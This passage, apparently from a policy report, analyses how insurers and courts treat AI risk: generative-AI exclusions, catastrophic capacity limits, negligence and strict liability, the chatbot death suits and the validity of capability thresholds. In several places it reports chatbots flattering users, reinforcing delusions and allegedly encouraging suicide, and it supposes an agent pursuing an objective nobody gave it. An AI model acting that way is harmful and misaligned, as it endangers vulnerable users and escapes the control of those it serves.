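A premium can rise gradually with risk. American property insurers, for example, charge less in towns with better fire protection, which the Insurance Services Office scores on a scale from 0 to 105.5. But insurers need firmer boundaries when they decide whether to offer cover, what to exclude, how much to pay and what counts as a single loss.

Insurers have not yet set thresholds for most AI risks. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk insurers carry is "silent", meaning it falls under policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. An insurer may not discover that it has covered a chatbot's mistakes until somebody files a claim.

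The Insurance Services Office, the part of the data company Verisk that writes standard policy wording, has written optional exclusions for generative AI. The exclusions have a January 2026 edition date and apply to commercial general liability policies, which cover businesses against other people's claims for injury and damage. The broadest form removes cover for claims of bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury arising from generative AI. Another removes cover only for advertising injury, and a third applies to claims that arise after a contractor has finished a job.

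All three exclusions define generative AI broadly. The Big I, an association of American insurance agents, reports in *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* that the definition covers any machine-learning system or model that is trained on data and can create content, including text, images and code. This includes both a program that drafts emails and a model that can design a cyberattack. An insurer using this definition doesn't need to know the model's capability level, because the exclusion depends on whether generative AI was involved in the loss.

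An AI exclusion can apply even when AI played only a small part in the work. Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, gives the example of a builder who uses AI for one cost estimate but otherwise works as usual. If the estimate contributes to a later claim, the broadest exclusion could apply. Some insurers have written exclusions that go further. The insurance-law blog Policyholder Pulse reports that Hamilton Insurance Group has used an exclusion for claims "in any way involving" generative AI. The definitions in AI exclusions also don't distinguish a company's own AI tools from services it buys. Presenters cited in the Big I's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* predicted that this would create a "broad sweep" when customers make claims.

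These exclusions have spread quickly, but published accounts differ on what has been counted. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies by mid-2026. Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found 4,078 state-level records up to 31 July across several kinds of business insurance, and that 2,369 of them were already in force. His account is more detailed and probably describes the data better.

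The figure counts filings with state regulators, not policies. One insurer that files the same form in 30 states could account for 30 records, and it may never attach the form to a policy. AIG told the Wall Street Journal that it adopts the standard forms automatically. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported growing interest in the exclusions in July, so more insurers may be planning to use them.

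The broker Marsh opposes the exclusions and has told leading insurers that excluding AI will increase uncertainty and disputes. Marsh represents companies that buy insurance, so it has reason to object, but wording this broad does seem likely to cause disputes. Trout and colleagues defend exclusions as a healthy correction to policies whose prices did not account for AI, provided that insurers then offer separate AI cover.

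A few insurers cover AI losses, with limits that are low by the standards of large companies. Munich Re, which mainly insures other insurers, sells a policy that pays up to $50 million for errors by AI models. Trout and colleagues put the highest limits on standalone AI policies at about the same amount, and estimate that the largest business users will need ten to a hundred times as much coverage.

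Insurance policies define AI in different ways. Bloomberg Law quotes one that covers systems using "human-defined objectives" and another that covers systems with "varying levels of autonomy" that may adapt after deployment. If an agent pursued an objective that nobody had given it, an insurer might argue that the loss fell outside the first definition. Some policies cover a model only if the customer has declared it and uses it for the declared purpose. A customer who switched to a newer model during the policy period could lose cover, even if the new model were safer.

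Insurers can also make a safety standard a condition of cover. Trout and colleagues compare four standards for AI and find that only AIUC-1, which Trout's own company maintains, requires a system to reach set scores in performance tests. AIUC-1 has a test and a cut-off, like a developer's threshold, but it measures how safely an agent works for the business that deploys it, for example whether it invents facts or leaks data. An agent could therefore pass even if its underlying model has dangerous knowledge of virology, or fail because a harmless model is unreliable.

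After a loss, the insurer has to decide what caused it and whether the policy covers that cause. Some insurers exclude losses caused by failures in the underlying model, such as an invented fact or an outage, because one failure could affect many customers at once. For the brokerage agent, an investigator might run the same instructions through the model without the brokerage's software. If the model makes the same mistake, the exclusion probably applies. If it doesn't, the brokerage may have configured the system badly, and the policy should pay. This test only works if the brokerage kept detailed logs.

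The insurer must also decide whether related failures are one loss or many. Suppose one flaw causes 400 customers to lose $500,000 each, and the policy has a $50 million limit and a $1 million deductible (the part of each loss that the policyholder bears). The insurer pays nothing if these are 400 separate losses, because each is below the deductible, but it pays $50 million if they are one loss of $200 million. Trout and colleagues suggest that policies specify in advance whether, for example, similar errors caused by one bad dataset count as one loss.

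None of the policies and forms that these sources describe uses a developer's capability level to decide eligibility, price or cover, though private contracts with the largest developers might. A developer's findings could affect its insurance even if the policy doesn't mention them. David Sacks, an investor on a new White House task force on AI, has suggested that insurers could sometimes refuse to pay under policies protecting company directors if staff had reported a safety problem internally. Reporting that a model had crossed a dangerous level might count, which would give companies a reason to write fewer reports.

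### Why the worst losses may exceed private capacity

Insurers depend on most of their customers not claiming in the same year. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. It will pay $10 million a year on average. If the claims are independent, it will pay more than $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. If they all come from one flaw in a model that every customer uses, it will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other.

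The average loss is the same in both cases, but the insurer needs access to about $20 million in the first case and $1 billion in the second. If investors want 8% a year for putting that money at risk, the capital costs $1.6 million a year in the first case and $80 million in the second. Total premiums, before running costs and profit, would have to rise from about $12 million to about $90 million. Many customers would not pay that much, so insurers exclude losses from shared causes or keep coverage limits low.

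Several kinds of event could cause AI losses for many policyholders at once. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together supply more than 80% of the market for models that businesses build on. In 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, and withdrew it about a week later. A change like this can affect every application built on the model. A court ruling that expands liability could also increase losses across many policies. Insurers have some protection because many software companies keep a rival's model ready as a backup and developers fix flaws quickly. Trout and colleagues judge that accumulation risk is currently low or manageable through exclusions, but expect this to change soon as businesses depend more on AI.

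The catastrophes that concern AI developers could be far larger. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI disasters that cost less than about $50 billion, and almost none for anything worse, such as an AI-assisted biological attack. They put the direct, health-related losses from COVID-19 in the United States alone at more than $10 trillion.

Anthropic has given investors a similar warning. In June, it announced that it had submitted a draft registration statement for a public share offering (Anthropic, 2026). In the statement, as quoted by the National Law Review, Anthropic warned that no single insurer, and potentially not even "the insurance industry in the aggregate", might have enough capacity or expertise to cover the losses from a catastrophic AI incident. It added that it might be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or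 at all.

Companies have a legal incentive to list every conceivable risk in such documents, so the warning is not an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. But the insurance market supports the point about capacity. George Lewin-Smith, chief executive of the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest AI companies are willing to buy billions of dollars of cover and that nobody sells it. His company would benefit from demand for AI insurance, but he seems unlikely to have invented a claim that his own industry cannot take on this business.

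Trout and colleagues propose that the leading developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, to cover one another against catastrophe. Nuclear power companies already have one. The members would share the cost of a disaster, so each would have a reason to watch the others' safety. Catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens, could provide some additional coverage, and governments would have to cover the largest losses.

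Any such insurer would need evidence about dangerous capabilities, but developers cannot hand over everything they know about weapons. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers reward customers who share summary scores from technical tests. Their suggestion is for ordinary business systems, but it might also suit secret tests, because the insurer could receive a result without seeing the questions. The insurer would then have to trust the test. An insurer that received only Astra's ExploitBench score, for example, could not have known about OpenAI's doubts about the test. A government body or independent auditor that had seen the whole test would probably have to vouch for it.

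### Whether insurers can act as regulators

Insurance can make companies less careful because the insurer pays for part of the damage. This is called moral hazard. Insurers can counter it by charging careless customers more, inspecting their systems or refusing to cover them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurance reduces harm overall when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

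Trout first gives several reasons to think that AI developers take too little care. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so it has less reason to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt it many times over. Developers are racing one another for customers, and a company that pays for safety research shares the benefits with its rivals. The founders of young technology companies also tend to be overconfident.

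Trout then asks whether insurers would do anything about it, which depends on the kind of risk, customer and insurer and on how competitive the market is. He thinks insurers could do the most good with catastrophic accidents that harm people other than a company's customers, because customers have little reason to punish the company for them. He recommends one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, that covers a few major developers for the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. He doesn't expect this arrangement to emerge unless a law requires it, and he would not let a developer meet that requirement through an insurer it alone owned, because the developer would then be inspecting itself.

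Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are more doubtful in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). Trout cites them for cases in which insurers charged too little to win customers, failed to work together, or encouraged policyholders to tick boxes and hide damaging information. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff (2025) extend these doubts to AI in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, with cyber insurance as their precedent.

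Cyber insurance has a mixed record of improving security. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, a normal security measure. But Trout and colleagues think competition for customers kept insurers from insisting on such measures earlier, which might have reduced the surge in ransomware attacks in 2020 and 2021. Cyber insurance can also encourage crime, because attackers know an insured victim is better able to pay.

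Trout and colleagues give two pieces of evidence that careful cyber insurers reduce losses. The quarter of large American cyber insurers with the lowest claims relative to premiums did much better than the market average every year from 2018 to 2024, and the gap between the best and worst quarters widened during the ransomware surge. A German survey found that cyber losses at insured companies rose by about 70% over four years, compared with about 250% across the economy.

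Both comparisons are consistent with insurers improving security, but the results would look much the same if insurers had chosen safer customers. The American figures sort insurers by their results, so the best quarter will always look better than average, even if luck explains much of the difference. In Germany, the companies that bought insurance may already have been more careful than those that didn't.

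Dangerous capabilities are harder for insurers to cover than ordinary cybersecurity risks. Many of the thresholds concern help for people who intend to do harm, and Trout and colleagues concede that insurers will always struggle to control or price criminal misuse. Current coverage limits are also too low to give insurers much reason to try to prevent it. An insurer that owes at most $50 million after a $100 billion disaster bears no more than 0.05% of the cost. Spending $100 million to prevent the disaster might be well worth it for society, but the insurer would be spending twice the most it could owe.

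Riedenstein reports a warning from Kai Zenner, who works for a member of the European Parliament, that small European businesses could also lose out if insurers rather than regulators took the lead on AI safety. Most of them use AI rather than develop it, and some might give it up if cover became unavailable or too expensive.

A mutual insurer owned by AI developers would have a stronger reason to use capability levels than any present insurer, because its members would pay for one another's disasters. It could refuse to cover a member that released a model above an agreed level without agreed safeguards. But the members would also be competitors setting a level for their own products.

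## What courts ask when AI causes harm

Unlike an insurer facing a risk it cannot price, a court cannot turn away a claim because the technology is new. If someone sues an AI developer over a loss and the parties don't settle, a judge or jury has to decide whether the developer must pay for it. In the United States, the rules come mostly from tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which judges have developed case by case and which varies by state.

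Judges have had few chances to apply tort law to AI. In the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the lawyers who asked to have a group of chatbot suits heard together noted "a paucity of appellate authority" on the subject. Any prediction of how a court would treat a capability threshold therefore has to start from the general rules of tort law.

### Negligence and the cost of precautions

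Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused harm of a kind the law compensates.

Companies generally owe a duty of care when their own conduct creates a risk of physical injury. American courts are much less willing to make a careless company pay for strangers' purely financial losses. If an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down a port, an injured crane operator would have a better claim than an exporter who lost a contract. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes damage measured in dollars, but a court might not award compensation for all of it.

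To decide whether the defendant took reasonable care, courts sometimes use a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. A precaution is due if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. For a precaution that reduces a risk without removing it, the Hand formula becomes

$$B < (P_0 - P_1) \times L$$

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P*₀ the chance of the loss without it, *P*₁ the chance with it and *L* the size of the loss.

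Suppose a developer could spend $5 million a year on monitoring that would cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion loss from 2% to 1%. The monitoring would prevent $10 million of expected harm a year, so leaving it out would be careless, whether or not the model had crossed any threshold. If the monitoring cost $15 million a year, leaving it out would not be careless by this test, even for a model at OpenAI's Critical level.

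The formula applies to each further precaution separately. If spending another $8 million would cut the chance from 1% to 0.5%, it would prevent only $5 million of expected harm, so the developer could reasonably stop after the first measure. Economists call this stopping point the efficient level of care, which Trout defines as the point where the cost of a little more precaution equals the benefit to society.

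Crossing a threshold can still affect the result by changing what a developer ought to believe about the risk. Before testing, the developer might reasonably have put the yearly chance of the loss at 0.2%. Monitoring that halved that chance would have prevented $1 million of expected harm, too little to justify its $5 million cost. If test results then raise a reasonable estimate to 2%, the developer ought to monitor, because doing so would prevent $10 million of expected harm. But a result just below the company's threshold that raised the estimate to 1.5% would have the same effect, since the monitoring would prevent $7.5 million of expected harm.

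Juries rarely do this arithmetic, and for AI the figures would be little better than guesses. Courts more often ask in general terms how likely and serious the foreseeable harm was, and how much trouble it would have been to reduce it.

The injured person must also show that reasonable care would probably have prevented the harm. In the first example, the monitoring would have stopped only half of the losses, so a victim with no other evidence would fall just short of proving that it would have stopped theirs. The developer might then pay nothing despite having been careless. Some courts accept a doubling of risk as a guide to whether carelessness caused the harm, so the size of a measured uplift matters, but a capability level alone does not show that size.

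A deliberate crime by someone else complicates the claim further, because courts have sometimes held that such a crime breaks the link between the defendant's carelessness and the harm. But the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, recognises that conduct can be careless precisely because it foreseeably lets another person do wrong. A threshold could help a victim considerably here, because a developer that named "a novice builds a known virus" as the danger its threshold addresses would struggle to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable.

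Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) would go further in *Catastrophic Liability*. They want AI companies to be clearly responsible for misuse of their systems, and point out that nuclear operators remain liable for harm third parties cause if the operators fail to secure their plants. The comparison fits a developer that lets someone steal its model better than one whose customer lies about the purpose of a question.

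A developer can also be careless about one particular user. Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a complaint the law firm filed for an anonymous woman, includes a claim for negligent entrustment, which means supplying something to a person who the supplier knows, or should know, is likely to use it dangerously. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that, in what appears to be the same case, a California judge ordered OpenAI in April 2026 to keep an alleged stalker's account suspended until a further hearing. The woman says that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to harass her and that the chatbot reinforced his delusions. The negligent entrustment claim depends mostly on what OpenAI knew about him, and the model's skill at biology or hacking is irrelevant to it.

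### Defective products

Under strict product liability, a seller must pay for injuries caused by a defect in its product, even if it took reasonable care. The defect can lie in the design or in a failure to warn. Depending on the state, a design may be defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, rely on the first test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

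A dangerous ability is not in itself a defect. Security teams want a model like Astra because it can find flaws in software. A person injured in a cyberattack would have to point to a fault in the design, such as safeguards that criminals could easily get around. Tests of those safeguards would therefore help the court more than the capability level would. In OpenAI's tests, the safeguards on Astra's public version were much harder to get around than those on its predecessor. Someone harmed through the older model might argue that a safer design was possible, and OpenAI could reply that the better safeguards did not exist when it released that model.

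A threshold finding could support a failure-to-warn claim because it shows what the developer knew. But warnings protect people who want to use a product safely. They do little for an attacker's victims, who may never have used the model, because the attacker does not want to protect them.

Lawyers also dispute whether a chatbot is a product or a service, because strict product liability usually does not apply to services. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes courts as moving away from a general answer and asking instead whether a particular feature works like something product law already covers, such as a warning, a default setting or a safety mechanism. A plaintiff can then sue over a missing age check or a weak refusal system without persuading the court that all software is a product.

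### Abnormally dangerous activities

A company that carries on an abnormally dangerous activity, such as blasting with explosives, must pay for the harm it causes, however careful it was. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of tort law that many courts still use despite a newer version, lists six factors for courts to weigh together when deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous.

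| Factor | What a capability finding contributes |
|---|---|
| A high risk of some harm | Something, though it leaves out the number of attackers and the defences they face |
| Harm likely to be great | A good deal, since companies choose thresholds with very large harms in mind |
| Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk | Little, because the answer depends on safeguards |
| The activity is not common | Nothing |
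| The place is unsuitable | Nothing, and the factor hardly fits software |
| The danger outweighs the value to the community | Only the danger; the tests do not measure benefits |

The Restatement (Third) reduces these to two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use.

Whether AI is in common use depends on how the court describes the activity. According to papers filed with the Superior Court of California, OpenAI claimed more than 700 million weekly ChatGPT users in August 2025, so using a chatbot is common. But only a few companies train models that can attack well-defended networks.

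The condition about reasonable care creates an awkward choice for both sides. Under its framework, OpenAI releases a High or Critical model only after concluding that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. If that conclusion is correct, reasonable care works and the case for strict liability is weak. A victim who wants strict liability has to show that the danger remains even with good safeguards, which makes it harder to argue in the same suit that better safeguards would have prevented the harm. A capability level assigned before safeguards are added doesn't settle whether the danger remains when reasonable care is taken.

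Where strict liability applies, a defendant may be liable even when a criminal caused the harm. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves blew up stored explosives to hide their theft, and the Alaska Supreme Court held the companies responsible for the storage strictly liable for the damage. The ruling could help victims of AI misuse, but a court would first have to accept that running an AI model resembles storing explosives.

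### Threshold findings as evidence

A threshold finding is most likely to reach a court as evidence of what the developer knew and whether it acted reasonably. Plaintiffs can often obtain such findings. Chambers warns that even defendants who win may first have to hand over extensive material on their design decisions, internal tests and risk assessments.

If a company releases a model above its threshold without the promised safeguards, a victim could use the internal test report to show that the company knew of the danger, and the framework to show that it considered those safeguards necessary. If the company deliberately ignored the finding, the victim might also seek punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant.

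When OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution, it admitted that the system might be dangerous. That admission is a good reason to expect OpenAI to take care, but it would not show that the system had helped an attacker. Likewise, the lack of a designation does not show that a company took care. If the company designated nothing because its tests were crude, it may have been careless in testing, and "our model was below the threshold" would then be a poor defence.

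Courts generally treat a company's internal rules as evidence of reasonable care but don't let them set the legal standard. Two developers might release similar models without outside testing, though only one had promised such testing in its framework. If breaking an internal rule automatically counted as negligence, only that developer would be liable, and its lawyers would soon advise it to promise less. If following an internal rule were a complete defence, companies could reduce their duties by writing weaker rules.

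Industry custom has a similar status. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs lacked one, but the court found a breach of the duty of care because a receiver cost so little compared with the cargo lost. Kierans and colleagues conclude that voluntary standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, already have some legal force because a court can use them to decide what counts as reasonable practice.

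A plaintiff can also use the tugboat case to attack a standard. A developer could prove that its framework was as good as everyone else's and still lose if all of them were inadequate. The plaintiff's lawyer could cite the low scores that developers' frameworks received in the study for SaferAI. Legislators can change this by creating a statutory safe harbour, but without one, meeting a shared threshold would give a developer evidence for its defence without guaranteeing that it wins.

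A developer can be sued over its public promises even without a particular injury. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly for claiming that its products were safe when they were not (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states cite an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, whistleblowers' concerns, and OpenAI's own admissions about the Hugging Face break-in. Iowa has a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents. A developer that publishes thresholds and then doesn't follow them could face the same kind of suit.

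### The chatbot death suits

The most serious AI injury claims to reach the courts so far concern chatbots that people confided in. These claims don't depend on any of the capabilities that developers' thresholds describe.

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot service Character.AI, and Google after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida let her claims for defective design and failure to warn proceed. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that the case settled before the court reached the merits, with the question of whether the chatbot was a product still open.

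*Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle several such suits. The Florida court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* therefore shows that claims like these can survive an early attempt to dismiss them, but not that they would win at trial.

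Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT gave him detailed instructions for suicide and discouraged him from confiding in his parents, and that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages but nobody acted. The case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, is still unresolved.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company, in its answer, blames misuse and "unforeseeable use" and points out that its terms of service forbid asking for advice on self-harm. OpenAI also says that Adam had suicidal thoughts years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot directed him more than 100 times to crisis resources and trusted people. The family's lawyer objects that Adam used the chatbot just as OpenAI had programmed it to act.

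On 3 February 2026 the Superior Court of California grouped *Raine* with 11 other ChatGPT suits for joint handling and paused them all until a judge was assigned to the group. OpenAI had supported the grouping and the Raines had opposed it. The group has since grown. Four more people or families sued in San Francisco on 14 October, and Bernard and Hendrix report that the organisation behind the new suits expects them to join the group. Mondaq notes that the court in *Raine* had not resolved duty, defect or causation.

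In one case, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had encouraged his belief that she was spying on him. A bank acting for her estate sued OpenAI in state court, and his estate sued in federal court. In April 2026 the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, let both suits continue. His reason, quoted in Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, was that whether the model encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it encouraged them in a way that caused Soelberg's suicide. The ruling didn't decide whether OpenAI was liable for either death, but it shows that a court may consider causation separately for each victim even when the user, the model and the conversations are the same.

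Adam Raine used GPT-4o, which OpenAI had rated below High in every area it tracked. If courts treated that rating as proof of reasonable care, they would dismiss claims about dangers that the rating did not cover. The plaintiffs in the grouped cases complain of a memory that stored intimate details, a humanlike manner, flattery and constant encouragement to keep talking. A model could have all of these features without being able to provide useful information about viruses.

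### Strict liability and damages for near misses

Some scholars want courts or legislatures to change liability rules before a catastrophe. The best-known proposal comes from Gabriel Weil, a law professor who also contributed to the insurance report by Trout and colleagues. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that negligence is too weak for advanced AI because courts can judge whether a company skipped an obvious precaution, but are badly placed to judge whether it should have done more safety research or never trained the model. Weil would treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous. Developers would then pay for the harm however careful they had been, so they would have reason to consider anything that might reduce it, including holding a model back.

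Strict liability still fails when the harm is larger than the company can pay, or so large that no court is left to award damages. Weil's answer is to collect the money earlier. If a small accident shows that a much larger one was possible, he would let the court add punitive damages for the disaster that didn't happen. A simplified version of the calculation is

$$D = \frac{q \times (H - W)}{p}$$

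where *D* is the extra award in each near-miss case, *q* the yearly chance of a catastrophe, *H* its harm, *W* the most the company could pay, and *p* the yearly chance of a near miss that leads to a successful claim.

As an invented example, suppose a catastrophe has a 0.01% chance of happening each year and would cause $1 trillion in harm, of which the company could pay only $100 billion. The unpaid harm averages $90 million a year. If there is a 1% chance each year of a successful claim over a near miss, that claim should carry $9 billion in punitive damages for the company to face the full expected cost. Weil would also want the award to reflect how much precautions against the smaller accident would reduce the chance of the catastrophe.

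A capability finding could help a court decide whether an accident was a near miss. If an agent damages one company's files, evidence that it could also have disabled a power grid makes the incident more alarming. But the size of the award depends on *q*, and no test gives a figure for it. If the court's estimate of *q* is ten times too high, the defendant pays $9 billion instead of $900 million.

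American law would make such awards difficult. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, a requirement that Weil would relax. The Supreme Court also said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. If the accident in the example caused $50 million of harm, the award would be 180 times the compensation. The Court had allowed a much larger ratio in *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), partly because the defendant's scheme could have caused far more harm than it did. That gives Weil's idea some support in precedent, but basing a safety policy on it would still be risky.

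In the RAND primer *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey conclude that developers already face considerable liability under existing law, particularly if they fall short of the industry's leading safety practices, but that nobody can be sure how courts will apply that law to AI. On this view, developers have good reason to take more care now, without waiting for a court to call AI abnormally dangerous.

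Others have replied to Weil that a developer who pays for every harm but receives only part of the benefit may withhold useful models. They add that large penalties for near misses give developers a reason to hide those incidents. By contrast, Trout finds that insurers could reduce harm most under a no-fault system, especially one that makes a single party responsible, because they would know who had to pay.

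The case for strict liability seems strongest for accidents with a developer's own agents, because the developer controls most of what could cause them. It is weaker for misuse by customers, because a developer may have no practical way to tell a criminal from a researcher. The model could have the same capability level in both situations.

### The European Union's new rules

Europe is changing its law through a new Product Liability Directive, which replaces rules from 1985. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. People can claim without proving carelessness for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, some damage to property, and loss of data. Businesses cannot use the directive to recover their own losses.

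The injured person still has to prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court must presume that a product was defective in any of these situations:

- the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to produce;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of harm that occurred;
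- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows they are likely. The defendant can rebut these presumptions.

A company's own capability threshold would not create a presumption of defect, because it isn't a mandatory requirement. A legal duty attached to a threshold might create one, if a court regards the duty as a product safety requirement aimed at that kind of harm. The disclosure rule could matter more in practice. If a developer refused a court's order to produce its threshold findings, the court could presume that the product was defective.

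Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability doesn't shrink because a third party contributed to the damage, such as a hacker who exploited a security flaw in the product. The product must still be defective, so a model's help to an attacker would count only if the court decided that people were entitled to expect better safeguards. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control can become liable as its manufacturer. This may apply to companies that strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and sell the result.

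The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier, but Kierans and colleagues note that the proposal was abandoned in early 2025. Negligence claims are therefore still governed mostly by national law, and the same threshold finding could carry different weight in French and German courts.

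## Why one test result can justify three different answers

A mathematics exam may be a good guide to whether a pupil is ready for the next course but a poor guide to whether the pupil would make a good engineer. The second conclusion needs much more support, even though the score is the same. Researchers in educational testing say that validity belongs to a particular interpretation or use of a score, not to the test itself. The same principle applies when a developer, an insurer and a court read one report on a model's dangerous capabilities.

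### Validity for a use

Two American testing theorists, Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, did most to establish the principle. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026), a paper on how people interpret evaluations of generative AI, summarises their views. Messick (1989) wanted evaluators to examine both what a measurement supports and the social consequences of using it. Kane (2013) wanted them to write down every inference from the observations to the proposed use, along with the assumptions behind it. In his view, more ambitious claims need more evidence. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a set of professional guidelines, also make responsibility for how a test is used a basic requirement, according to *From Evaluated Models to Evaluation Aids* (2026), a study of programming exams.

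Some theorists disagree and treat validity as a feature of the instrument. They say a thermometer is valid because temperature causes its readings, whatever anyone does with them. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which applies validity theory to tests of machine-learning models, regards the two accounts as complementary but follows Kane's because it examines what people can infer from scores. It lists the rule that turns a score into a decision separately from the model, the test data and the scoring method. Two institutions could therefore use the same model, data and scoring method but apply different rules to the resulting score.

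Validity has received limited attention in AI evaluation, according to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026). A virology example shows why it matters. A researcher on the 2025 biology trial, writing for the evaluation group METR (2026), recalls that OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Yet trial participants with access to LLMs, including o3, completed the core procedure no more often than those without. The score supports the claim that o3 answers virology questions well. The claim that o3 helps a novice build a virus also assumes that novices ask the right questions, notice bad answers and have enough manual skill to follow good ones.

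These chains of assumptions are harder to check when different organisations supply the parts. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) observes that AI evidence commonly comes from separate studies that somebody later joins into a larger argument. It proposes comparing the studies field by field to see whether they connect. For example, a study of what a model knows and a study of how well a system refuses requests may not connect if they covered different versions. As Kane warns, strong evidence for one part of an argument does not make up for weak evidence elsewhere.

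### Where a yes-or-no decision should change

People who agree on what a result means may still need different amounts of certainty before they act. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to add safeguards to a model that may be dangerous. Let *p* be the probability that it is dangerous, *C* the loss from adding safeguards needlessly, and *D* the loss from failing to add them when they are needed, minus what they would have cost.

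If the developer adds safeguards, it wastes *C* whenever the model turns out to be harmless, so the expected cost of that mistake is (1 − *p*) × *C*. If it leaves them out, the expected cost is *p* × *D*. It should act when the second figure is larger:

$$p \times D > (1-p) \times C \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C}{C+D}$$

Suppose needless safeguards cost $5 million and a missed danger costs $100 million. Adding safeguards has the lower expected cost when the probability of danger is above 5/105, or about 4.8%. At a probability of 10%, leaving them out has an expected cost of $10 million, compared with $4.5 million for adding them.

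The cut-off depends on how well the safeguards work and on whose losses count. If the safeguards would prevent only half of the harm, *D* falls to about $50 million and the cut-off rises to about 9%. A developer that counted only $5 million of the harm as its own would wait to act until the probability reached 50%. Two developers who agree on the evidence can therefore make different decisions about whether to act.

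The formula assumes that the model is either dangerous or harmless and that the developer has only two options, although real developers can also restrict access or run more tests. It still explains why it can be reasonable to add safeguards based on weak evidence.

### One invented result and three decisions

Suppose 10% of models like this one are dangerous. A test is positive for 90% of dangerous models (its sensitivity) and 20% of harmless ones (its false-positive rate). Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous, and 90 of those test positive. Of the 900 harmless models, 180 also test positive. A model that tests positive therefore has a 33% chance of being dangerous (90 of 270), and one that tests negative has a 1.4% chance (10 of 730).

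Suppose also that a developer's insurer would pay an average of $30 million a year in misuse claims for a dangerous model and nothing for a harmless one.

| Decision | Rule | After a positive result (33%) | After a negative result (1.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer: add safeguards? | Yes, if the chance of danger is above 4.8% | Yes | No |
| Court: was the model dangerous? | Proved, if more likely than not | Not proved | Not proved |
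| Insurer: expected misuse claims | Multiply the chance by the loss | $10 million | $410,000 |

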